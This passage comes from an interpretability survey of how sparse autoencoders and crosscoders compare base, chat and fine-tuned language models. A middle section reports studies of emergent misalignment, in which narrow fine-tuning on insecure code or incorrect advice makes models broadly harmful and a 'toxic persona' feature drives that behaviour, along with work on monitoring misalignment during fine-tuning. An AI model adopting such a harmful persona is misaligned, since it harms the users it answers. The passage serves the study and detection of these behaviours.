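where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $q$ is the overall size of the partner's activations relative to the first feature's. If $c$ and $\rho$ are both 0.95 and the partner's activations are twice as large, the mismatch is 1.39. Multiplying the partner by the best constant reduces it to $1 - c^2\rho^2$, or 0.19. What remains comes from differences in direction and response. Size alone was a poor guide to which pairs passed, giving the wrong prediction for 1,102 of 2,560 pairs in one setting, compared with 41 for $\rho$ alone.

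### Converting between matched features

Once a match passes these checks, regression can put the two features on one scale. The simplest version fits a straight line, $g = \alpha + \beta f$, on tokens where both features are active. The slope $\beta$ is the change in B's activation per unit change in A's.

In the earlier example of two French features, the means when firing were 6 in SAE A and 2.5 in SAE B, with standard deviations of 4 and 1.5. Suppose these values also hold on the tokens where both fire, and the correlation there is 0.8. The slope depends on which feature the regression predicts:

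| Method | B units per A unit | B value expected when A is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict B from A | 0.30 | 4.3 |
| Predict A from B, then invert | 0.47 | 5.3 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.375 | 4.75 |

On the French word in that example, the activations were 12 and 5. B's activation is higher than the first method predicts and lower than the second predicts, so which feature looks stronger depends only on the direction of the regression.

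The cause is noise in both features. Suppose $t$ is the strength of the concept, $f = t + e$ and $g = \alpha + \beta t + e'$, where $e$ and $e'$ are unrelated errors from overlapping features and imperfect encoders. Predicting $g$ from $f$ gives an average slope of

$$\beta\,\frac{\text{Var}(t)}{\text{Var}(t)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

When we regress $g$ on $f$, noise in $f$ makes the line too flat, while noise in $g$ only makes the estimate less precise. If we instead regress $f$ on $g$, noise in $g$ flattens the line, so the inverted slope is too steep. The ratio of standard deviations is correct if noise makes up the same share of the variance in both features.

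A second SAE on model A gives another way to correct the slope. If its matching feature has activations $f'$, with errors unrelated to those in $f$ and $g$, then

$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(f',g)}{\text{Cov}(f',f)}$$

In the example, if noise makes up 20 per cent of the variance in each feature, the correction gives 0.375 instead of 0.30. Two SAEs that encode the same activation vectors probably share some errors, so the correction is likely too small.

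The choice of tokens also affects the slope. If zeros are included and both features fire on the same small share of tokens, predicting B from A gives a slope of 0.38, because the line mainly connects the many tokens at zero to the average active token. Excluding tokens where B is zero creates a different bias. It flattens the line because, among tokens with the weakest A activations, only those where B happened to exceed its threshold remain.

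Even an unbiased slope can't show which model has more of the concept overall, because converting activations with it removes any overall difference, just as giving each model its own scale factor does. The conversion is better suited to finding differences between the models on particular kinds of text. A researcher could fit the line on a general reference corpus and then check whether B's activations are consistently above it on French legal documents.

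## Reading two versions of a model with one autoencoder

To compare two versions of a model, researchers often skip matching features. They train an SAE on one version, apply it unchanged to a fine-tuned version, and interpret differences in feature activations as changes in concepts. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning, and finds that most of the change is in a small subset of features. *From Weights to Features* (2026) treats the frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system for measuring changes to a model.

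The main advantage of using one encoder for both models is that the features and weights are identical, so differences between autoencoder training runs cannot affect the comparison. If both models process the same text, any difference in a feature's activation must come from a difference in their activation vectors, though that difference may be unrelated to the concept the feature represents.

Using the same text isn't always possible. A base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, can't parse the special formatting of a chat model's prompts. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the vocabulary of the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, they had to format the prompts differently for each, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of the format.

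The way changes are averaged also affects the result. Most studies subtract a feature's mean activation in one model from its mean in the other. *From Weights to Features* instead averages the absolute change across tokens. If a feature rises by 1 on half the tokens and falls by 1 on the rest, the first measure is 0 and the second is 1.

### How a change in norm distorts the comparison

As the French example showed, longer activation vectors raise feature activations even if their directions stay the same. The rise differs between features. The table shows four features with a bias of $-1$, before and after fine-tuning that makes every activation vector 30 per cent longer. The projection is the dot product of the encoder direction and the activation vector. For the feature with a projection of 3, the activation rises from $3 - 1 = 2$ to $3.9 - 1 = 2.9$.

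| Projection before | Activation before | Activation after | Increase | Percentage rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | from zero |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 33% |

For a feature that was already active, the increase is 0.3 times its projection. Ranking features by absolute increase therefore puts the strongest first, while ranking by percentage increase puts the weakest first. A reader could mistake either list for a set of concepts that fine-tuning amplified, although no concept has changed relative to the others.

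A jump in L0 between the two models gives some warning of this, except in a TopK SAE.

### How well SAEs transfer

Most tests of transfer check whether an SAE trained on one version can reconstruct the other version's vectors. The first results for chat models, in 2024, were encouraging. An SAE trained on a middle layer of the base version of Mistral-7B explained 60.9 per cent of the variance in the chat version, compared with 69.2 per cent for an SAE trained on the chat version itself. Replacing the real vectors with the reconstructions raised the chat model's prediction loss by 0.10 for the base SAE and 0.08 for the chat SAE. The base SAE for Qwen 1.5 0.5B also transferred well.

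Those figures exclude the roughly 0.2 per cent of tokens with extreme norms, mostly beginning-of-text markers and line breaks. With those tokens included, the base SAE explained only 32.2 per cent of the variance.

The exception was Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE failed on the chat version, probably because the base and chat weights differ far more than is usual after fine-tuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* covers Gemma-2b fine-tuned for coding and Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, and again the SAE did much worse on Gemma. The SAE transferred better when the two versions' raw activation vectors were more similar, so comparing those vectors is a quick first check.

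Even the Mistral result is less reassuring for comparing activations than for reconstruction. On the same kind of text, the base SAE had 95 active features per token in the base model and 126 in the chat model. The SAE trained on the chat model also had more in the chat model, 101 compared with 72. A general increase in norm could explain both increases, but so could other changes. Either way, the base SAE's features fired about a third more often on average in the chat model, so a similar increase in one feature would not show a change specific to its concept.

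*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from pruning (setting some of a model's weights to zero) instead of fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, zeroed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B. The original SAE still explained 92 per cent of the variance, but its L0 fell from 11.4 to 4.5, so a comparison of activations would have found most concepts weakened. When Wanda, a different pruning method, removed the same share of weights, L0 stayed at 11.0.

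A change in massive activations alone can also change the variance explained. When Delisle and Tan reduced the massive activations in DINOv2-base by altering two neurons, total unexplained variance rose from 0.013 to 0.085, while the error outside PC1 barely changed. Fine-tuning that alters massive activations could have the same effect.

Transfer seems to be worst in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tests it on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. At five layers from 1 to 23, the base SAE and an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned version performed almost identically on that version. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE worsened the model's predictions clearly more than the other SAE did.

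Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured the change in feature activations directly. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared activations before and after with cosine similarity. These are the results for a logical reasoning task, using an SAE with 262,144 features:

| Layer | Cosine of activation vectors | Cosine of feature activations |
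|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its output reflects a change in the model's representations. That is true of the activation vectors, but a concept may not have changed in the same way as its feature. A small rotation of the vectors can push a feature across its threshold, and some of the active features in Karne's study of labels were already close to their thresholds.

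A uniform increase in norm would explain little of the fall at layer 22. In the table of four features above, the cosine between the activations before and after is over 0.999, because the strong features dominate it. A better explanation may be that the cosine between raw vectors hides much of the change. Suppose 90 per cent of each vector's squared length comes from a component that is the same for every token and that fine-tuning does not change. If the cosine between the remaining parts is 0.6, the cosine between the full vectors is still $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$.

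The clearest failure is in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), standard fine-tuning raised the original SAE's unexplained variance above 1 and removed about 80 per cent of its concepts, measured by feature overlap. The paper concludes that fine-tuning changed the basis of the representation itself. The error alone can't establish this, because adding the same large vector to every token could also raise unexplained variance above 1 while preserving all the differences between tokens. Whatever the cause, activations from such an SAE don't show what the fine-tuned model represents.

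### Ranking differences and testing them by steering

The best-known use of the shortcut comes from OpenAI. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after further fine-tuning on incorrect advice or insecure code, and looked for the responsible features as follows:

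1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message, and subtracted one mean from the other.
2. They ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation vector.
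4. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, using the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less.
5. They kept the 10 features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Steering against these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. It ranked tenth by increase. Others in the final ten ranked as low as 401st and 573rd, so the size of the increase was useful for drawing up a shortlist but not for choosing from it. Some of the discarded features may have risen because of general drift, while others may reflect real changes unrelated to misalignment. Steering can't distinguish the two.

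Wang and colleagues found further evidence that the persona feature's rise was more than drift. The increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from models fine-tuned on correct answers in the same subjects. Drift common to all fine-tuning would not produce that separation. Steering the original model with the feature also made it better at predicting the incorrect advice, so training on that advice directly rewards a higher activation.

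The ranking depends on the text. When Wang and colleagues used examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature fell to 58th, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with a stricter comparison. The researchers subtracted the activations of a model fine-tuned on good advice from those of a model fine-tuned on bad advice in the same field. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection to alignment and responded to things like prompt structure or particular tokens. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading the features' descriptions, and a fifth of these induced misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one Gemma 3 feature produced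 misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

Among these candidates, the size of the increase was unrelated to the effect of steering. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top-200 lists. At the best strength for each feature, the random features gave average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.20 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the hand-picked ones. Within a shortlist, then, what a feature responds to is a better guide to its steering effect than the size of its increase. The test doesn't show that size is uninformative across the whole dictionary, because all the features tested had unusually large increases.

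Wang and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning was brief, which kept the two versions similar enough for an ordinary SAE. They suggest that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders, which learn from both versions together.

### Correcting for drift

One correction is to match the fine-tuned model's vectors to the original's before encoding them. On neutral text, with no connection to the behaviour under study, measure each model's mean vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and typical distance from that mean $s$. Then transform each vector $\mathbf{x}$ from fine-tuned model B to the scale of original model A:

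$$\mathbf{x}' = \boldsymbol{\mu}_A + \frac{s_A}{s_B}\,(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B)$$

If every vector grew by 30 per cent, this restores the original activations exactly, including the zeros. It works less well if some vectors grew more than others. Using a median distance for $s$ and excluding massive-activation tokens from both statistics would keep a few extreme vectors from determining the correction.

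No published work appears to test this correction for comparing feature activations. The closest procedure is in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which tracks a frozen SAE's features on 115 neutral prompts during fine-tuning. It divides each change by the norm of the original model's mean vector. This makes different architectures easier to compare but doesn't remove drift. If that norm is 10, the misleading rise from 2 to 2.9 becomes 0.09 instead of zero.

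Control features can be used to detect drift without altering the vectors. If features for unrelated concepts also rise by 45 per cent, a 45 per cent rise in the refusal feature is unremarkable. The controls need to start with activations and biases similar to those of the refusal feature, since the same growth in norm raises weak features by a larger percentage than strong ones. No study seems to have validated matched control features for this purpose. Vetter and colleagues used random features to control for the effects of steering, not for the rise in activation.

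Their benign fine-tune is a stronger control because it can cancel the effects that fine-tuning in that field has on any model. But it cancels norm growth only if vectors grow equally in both fine-tuned models. If they grow by 25 per cent in the benign model and 30 per cent in the misaligned one, the example feature has activations of 2.75 and 2.9, a false difference of 0.15.

One could also choose a new threshold for each feature so that it fires on the same share of neutral tokens in both models. Raising the threshold would silence the feature that began to fire at 0.17, but would leave the other at 2.9. Multiplying the biases by 1.3 as well corrects both features, since it gives activations of $3.9 - 1.3 = 2.6$ and zero, and dividing by 1.3 then restores the original 2. No published work seems to have tested this either.

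There is direct evidence that brief retraining helps, at least for reconstruction. In the 2024 Mistral experiments, training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model raised the variance explained from 32.2 to 65.4 per cent, with the extreme tokens included, and lowered L0 from 170 to 86. An SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens explained 69.4 per cent of the variance, with an L0 of 101.

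But after retraining, the two models no longer share an encoder, which was the shortcut's main advantage. A feature's activation could change because the model changed or because the feature's own weights did. Running the retrained SAE on both models restores a common encoder, though that SAE may fit the original model less well.

### When a correction removes a real change

Each of these corrections assumes that changes on neutral text are irrelevant, but fine-tuning can change a model on all text. Suppose it raises the refusal feature's projection by 0.8 everywhere, from 1 to 1.8 on neutral text and from 3 to 3.8 on dangerous requests. Matching the means subtracts 0.8 from both, which removes the change. If the increase had occurred only on dangerous requests, the correction would have preserved it.

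Personas are a likely example, since a model can adopt one in every conversation. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones using persona features on a single evaluation prompt. The features separated the models less well on unrelated instructions. If those instructions were used as the neutral text, mean matching could remove part of the rise in the persona features' activations along with any drift.

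The more freedom a correction has, the more it can remove. A single scale factor can remove only a change in overall size, while separate thresholds can remove a change in how often any individual feature fires. An affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, can remove more than either. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used such maps to carry SAE weights between models of different sizes, and found that starting from a transferred SAE can halve the compute needed to train one on the larger model. But an affine map used to align a fine-tuned model with its original could undo a real doubling along the refusal direction as easily as a general increase in norm.

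It therefore makes sense to report activations before and after correction. A rise that appears only before correction might be drift or a change that affects all text. Steering can show whether the feature influences the behaviour, but not how much of its rise was drift.

### Using a third model to read both

Another way to get common units is to run both models' outputs through a third model, the reader, and leave their own internal vectors out of the comparison. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collect the texts that different models write in response to the same prompts and feed them all to Llama 3.3 70B, with one SAE of 65,536 features at layer 50. For each text, they record every feature as on or off based on its highest activation over all tokens. They then compare how often each feature is on in the two sets of texts, and have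 a language model check the resulting hypotheses against the texts.

One reader and one SAE process everything, so drift in the compared models' vectors can't affect the result. The models can differ in width, architecture and tokenisation, and the method works even when their weights are secret. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. In another, LLaVA-Next, whose language component began as Vicuna-7B, was 8.6 points more likely than Vicuna to insert stray words such as "nobody" into its answers.

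Jiang and colleagues tested this on sets of texts with known differences in film genre or tone. They scored the top five features on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the true difference) to 1 (the same as the true difference). The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

Answer length can distort the frequencies. Suppose a feature fires by chance on one token in 1,000, and one firing is enough to count it as present in an answer. It will then be counted in 18 per cent of 200-token answers but 45 per cent of 600-token answers, so a model that writes more will seem to express more concepts. The reader's dictionary also limits what the method can find. The SAE's developer had removed many harmful features from the labelled set, which makes this SAE a poor choice for studying misalignment.

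The larger limitation is that the reader measures concepts in the text, not in the model that wrote it. When 5 per cent of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was incorrect, Wang and colleagues saw a substantial rise in the toxic persona feature, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. A reader given that model's answers might have found nothing unusual.

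## Crosscoders and the search for features specific to one model

An SAE trained on one version of a model has no feature for anything that exists only in the other version. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning its features from both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design, partly to follow features through the layers of one model and partly to find internal differences between two models, which is called model diffing.

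### One list of activations, two decoders

Both models process the same text, so each token has two activation vectors, $\mathbf{x}^A$ from model A and $\mathbf{x}^B$ from model B. The crosscoder has an encoder for each model and adds their outputs together:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i^A\cdot\mathbf{x}^A + \mathbf{e}_i^B\cdot\mathbf{x}^B + b_i\right)$$

Two separate decoders then use this one list of feature activations to reconstruct the two vectors:

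$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = \mathbf{b}^A + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

Suppose A is a base model, B is its chat version, and the refusal feature's encoders give 4 for A and 6 for B. With a bias of $-2$, the feature's activation is $4 + 6 - 2 = 8$.

The activation of 8 doesn't show which model represents refusal more strongly, since encoder outputs of 0 and 10 would also give 8. Only the ratio of the decoder lengths distinguishes the models, and it is the same on every token. A crosscoder therefore gives one comparison per feature for all text. If the chat model represents refusal twice as strongly on medical questions and equally strongly elsewhere, a single refusal feature can only have a ratio in between.

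A crosscoder treats two representations as the same feature if they are active on the same text. The feature's two decoder directions don't have to be similar, or even have the same number of entries, so a crosscoder can compare models whose activation spaces have nothing in common.

The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty that adds up the decoder lengths:

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)$$

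An ordinary SAE trained on the two vectors joined end to end would instead use the length of the joined decoder, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|^2}$. The difference matters most for a feature that one model barely uses. If the decoder lengths are 3 and 0, raising the second to 0.1 increases the sum to 3.1 but the joined length only to about 3.002. Penalising the sum therefore pushes weak decoders all the way to zero. Lindsey and colleagues report that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and sparsity, and suggest it for uses where model-specific features don't matter.

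### Relative decoder norms

The usual measure of how specific a feature is to one model is the relative norm difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

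It is 0 if only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 if the decoders are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model uses it. Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6 and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. Other papers use the chat decoder's share of the two lengths, $\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|/(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|)$, which gives different numbers for the same feature:

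| Chat decoder length ÷ base decoder length | Relative norm difference | Share of total length | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | base-only |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.44 | shared |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 | shared |
| 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.57 | none |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | chat-only |

So a "chat-only" feature may still have a base decoder a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

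The row for 1.3 shows why the inputs need scaling. If fine-tuning makes every activation vector 30 per cent longer and changes nothing else, the chat decoders must also be 30 per cent longer to reconstruct them. Every shared feature then scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.3/1.3) \approx 0.62$ and falls outside the shared band. Dividing each model's vectors by that model's typical norm before training prevents this. Lindsey and colleagues scaled each layer in the same way in their single-model experiment, so that all layers would count about equally in the loss. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's longer vectors shifted the whole distribution of scores upwards, which they interpreted as the chat model amplifying representations it shares with the base model. That may be right, but an increase in norm unrelated to any particular concept would produce the same shift.

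In the first large test, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model and the rest shared. The decoder directions of shared features nearly always agreed between the models, though for a few thousand of these features the correlation was low or negative. Most model-specific features were hard to interpret.

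### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues showed that an L1 penalty can produce a base decoder of length zero for a concept that the base model does represent. Gaps between three groups of features are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that some features exist in only one model.

The penalty is a sum of one term per model, so ordinary shrinkage applies to each model's contribution separately. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda = 1$. Each contribution loses up to $\lambda/2 = 0.5$, which leaves 0.5 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this loss of the entire base contribution complete shrinkage. The missing 0.4 remains in the base model's reconstruction error. The correct relative norm difference is 0.8, which is outside the chat-only band, but the crosscoder's is 1, which is inside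 it.

Even partial shrinkage can move a feature into the wrong band. If shrinkage reduces strengths of 4 and 1 to 3.5 and 0.5, the relative norm difference rises from 0.875 to 0.93. In both examples, the penalty makes the models look more different than they are.

### Latent decoupling

The other artefact splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose that, when asked for bomb-making instructions, both models represent refusal along the same direction with a strength of 3. One shared feature with an activation of 3 and decoder lengths of 1 and 1 reconstructs both vectors, and its penalty is $3\lambda(1+1) = 6\lambda$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with an activation of 3 and a decoder of length 1, also reconstruct both vectors. Their combined penalty is $3\lambda + 3\lambda = 6\lambda$, so the L1 loss is the same for both solutions.

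Suppose a base model and a chat model both represent refusal on some requests, and each also represents it on some requests where the other does not. The most informative dictionary would have three refusal features, one for the requests where both models represent it and one for each model's remaining requests. But two features, one per model, can cover all of these requests with the same L1 penalty while taking up less of the dictionary. A reader would then see a chat-only refusal feature and might conclude that the base model does not represent refusal.

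BatchTopK does not penalise decoder length, so it removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling because it limits how many features can be active. On a request that both models recognise as one to refuse, the split solution uses two active features, while a single shared feature would be enough. This advantage depends on the dictionary having room for the shared feature as well as the two split ones.

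Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. They compared the chat decoder direction of each chat-only feature with the base decoder direction of each base-only feature, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features mostly fired on different text, so they may reflect a real difference in where the models use the same direction. In other pairs, the two features fired on much of the same text, as the bomb example would predict. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had such a close counterpart among the features with a relative norm difference below 0.6.

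### Latent scaling

To find out whether a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model, Minder and colleagues fit it to the base model's activation vectors directly. They take the feature's activations $f_t$ on many tokens $t$ and its chat decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$, and look for the multiplier $\beta$ that makes $\beta f_t\mathbf{d}$ as close as possible to the base vectors $\mathbf{x}_t$. The squared error is

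$$\sum_t\|\beta f_t\,\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{x}_t\|^2 = \beta^2\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_t f_t^2 \;-\; 2\beta\sum_t f_t\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t) \;+\; \sum_t\|\mathbf{x}_t\|^2$$

Its slope with respect to $\beta$ is zero at

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\,\sum_t f_t^2}$$

Suppose a feature has a decoder of length 1 and activations of 2 and 4 on two tokens. If the base vectors have projections of 1 and 2 along $\mathbf{d}$, then $\beta = (2 + 8)/(4 + 16) = 0.5$. If the base model instead represents the concept at full strength on the second token and not at all on the first, the projections are 0 and 4, and $\beta = 16/20 = 0.8$. So $\beta$ depends on both how strongly the base model represents the concept and how often it does so when the feature fires. Tokens with higher activations get more weight, and tokens where the feature is zero have no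 effect.

A small positive $\beta$ doesn't prove that the concept is present, because other concepts with overlapping directions also add to the projections. So can a constant part of the activation vectors. A constant projection of 0.5 on both tokens would give $\beta = 3/20 = 0.15$ in a base model that never represents the concept. Minder and colleagues therefore compute $\beta$ for both models and take the ratio

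$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 indicates a feature specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates a shared feature. The ratio also depends on input scale. If the chat vectors are 30 per cent longer, a perfectly shared feature has a ratio of $1/1.3 \approx 0.77$.

The ratio doesn't reveal which artefact produced a misleading feature, so Minder and colleagues compute two more versions. For the error ratio, they replace each model's vector with the part that the crosscoder's other features fail to reconstruct. For the reconstruction ratio, they replace it with the crosscoder's reconstruction. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's error, whereas decoupling leaves it in the base model's reconstruction, where a different feature supplies it. For the examples above, ignoring ordinary shrinkage in the decoupling case, the ratios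 are:

| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Feature correctly learned as shared | 1 | 1 |
| Complete shrinkage (strengths 1 and 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Decoupling | 0 | 1 |
| Feature specific to the chat model | 0 | 0 |

In the shrinkage row, the chat model's contribution has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, so its $\beta$ on the error is 2. The base model's $\beta$ is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The ratio, $0.8/2 = 0.4$, is correct because the shrunken activation divides both values and cancels.

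### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. They counted a chat-only feature as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of chat-only features overlapped considerably with those of shared features, which suggests decoupling, and error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests complete shrinkage.

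The BatchTopK crosscoder nevertheless had more features specific to the chat model. It had 979 features with both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 had a relative norm difference of at least 0.9, so that cutoff misses most of the 979. An L1 penalty drives weak decoders to zero and BatchTopK doesn't, so the same range of relative norm differences means different things in the two crosscoders.

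Within the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm difference was still a good guide. Its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. (These are presumably absolute values, since a feature more specific to the chat model should have lower ratios.)

Minder and colleagues then used patching to test whether the features affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation vector, added the chat contributions of a chosen group of features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. On 512 conversations, they measured how far the resulting predictions diverged from the chat model's normal ones. In each crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm differences and compared the top half with the bottom half.

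In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of the features reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent over the first nine tokens measured, excluding the opening token of each answer. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned useful features, but ranking them by decoder norm didn't identify them.

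The gap between 50 and 6 per cent may be somewhat overstated. The published formula adds each feature's chat contribution without removing its base contribution. If the experiment followed this formula exactly, it would have partly double-counted any feature that the models partly share, and the bottom half would contain more of those features.

Replacing the contributions of all the features at once reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens and 59 per cent over whole answers, with almost the same results for both crosscoders. Over whole answers, swapping only the two models' reconstruction errors reduced the divergence slightly more, so much of what makes the chat model different is missing from both dictionaries.

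Many of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. One fired on requests for harmful instructions. Its maximum activation was 76 on a question about building a bomb and zero on a remark about disliking French people. Another reached 48 on the remark but did not fire on the question. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's vectors at only those markers reduced the divergence at least as much as the best half of the features did.

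The choice of text format therefore affects which features a crosscoder finds. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes an L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained without Gemma's own markers because they often disrupt the base model. Of its 16,384 features, 265 (1.6 per cent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. The replication's smaller dictionary may also explain part of the gap. Minder and colleagues found even higher error ratios in the replication crosscoder than in their own.

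The artefacts may also explain some of the uninterpretable features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire on many tokens and respond to several unrelated concepts. In the L1 crosscoder, features that fired more often had higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the features most affected by the two artefacts were the hardest to interpret. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed neither pattern, although its model-specific features also fired more often than its shared ones.

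### New features and old features in new places

A feature can pass all of these tests even if its direction already existed in the base model. Suppose the base model has a direction for refusal but uses it only on text about someone declining an invitation, and chat training makes the model use the same direction for dangerous requests. A crosscoder can then learn a separate feature for refusal on dangerous requests. This feature has no base decoder and both its ratios are zero, which is correct because the base model doesn't represent refusal on those tokens.

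Minder and colleagues consider this a significant limitation, since the crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now fires in new places. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, comparing the chat decoder direction with the decoder directions of the base model's features can help, as it did for the 109 pairs. Another option is to steer the base model with the feature. If this produces the fine-tuned behaviour, the base model's later layers could already use that direction.

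The evidence also comes mostly from middle layers of small models, and from features on the chat side. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models, where they counted a candidate as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1 candidates | False | BatchTopK candidates | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
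| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK had fewer false candidates in every pair, but it had no candidates for the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning. Using the ratios instead of the norms helped only a little. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK features had both ratios below 0.2, and in the reasoning comparison none did.

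### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

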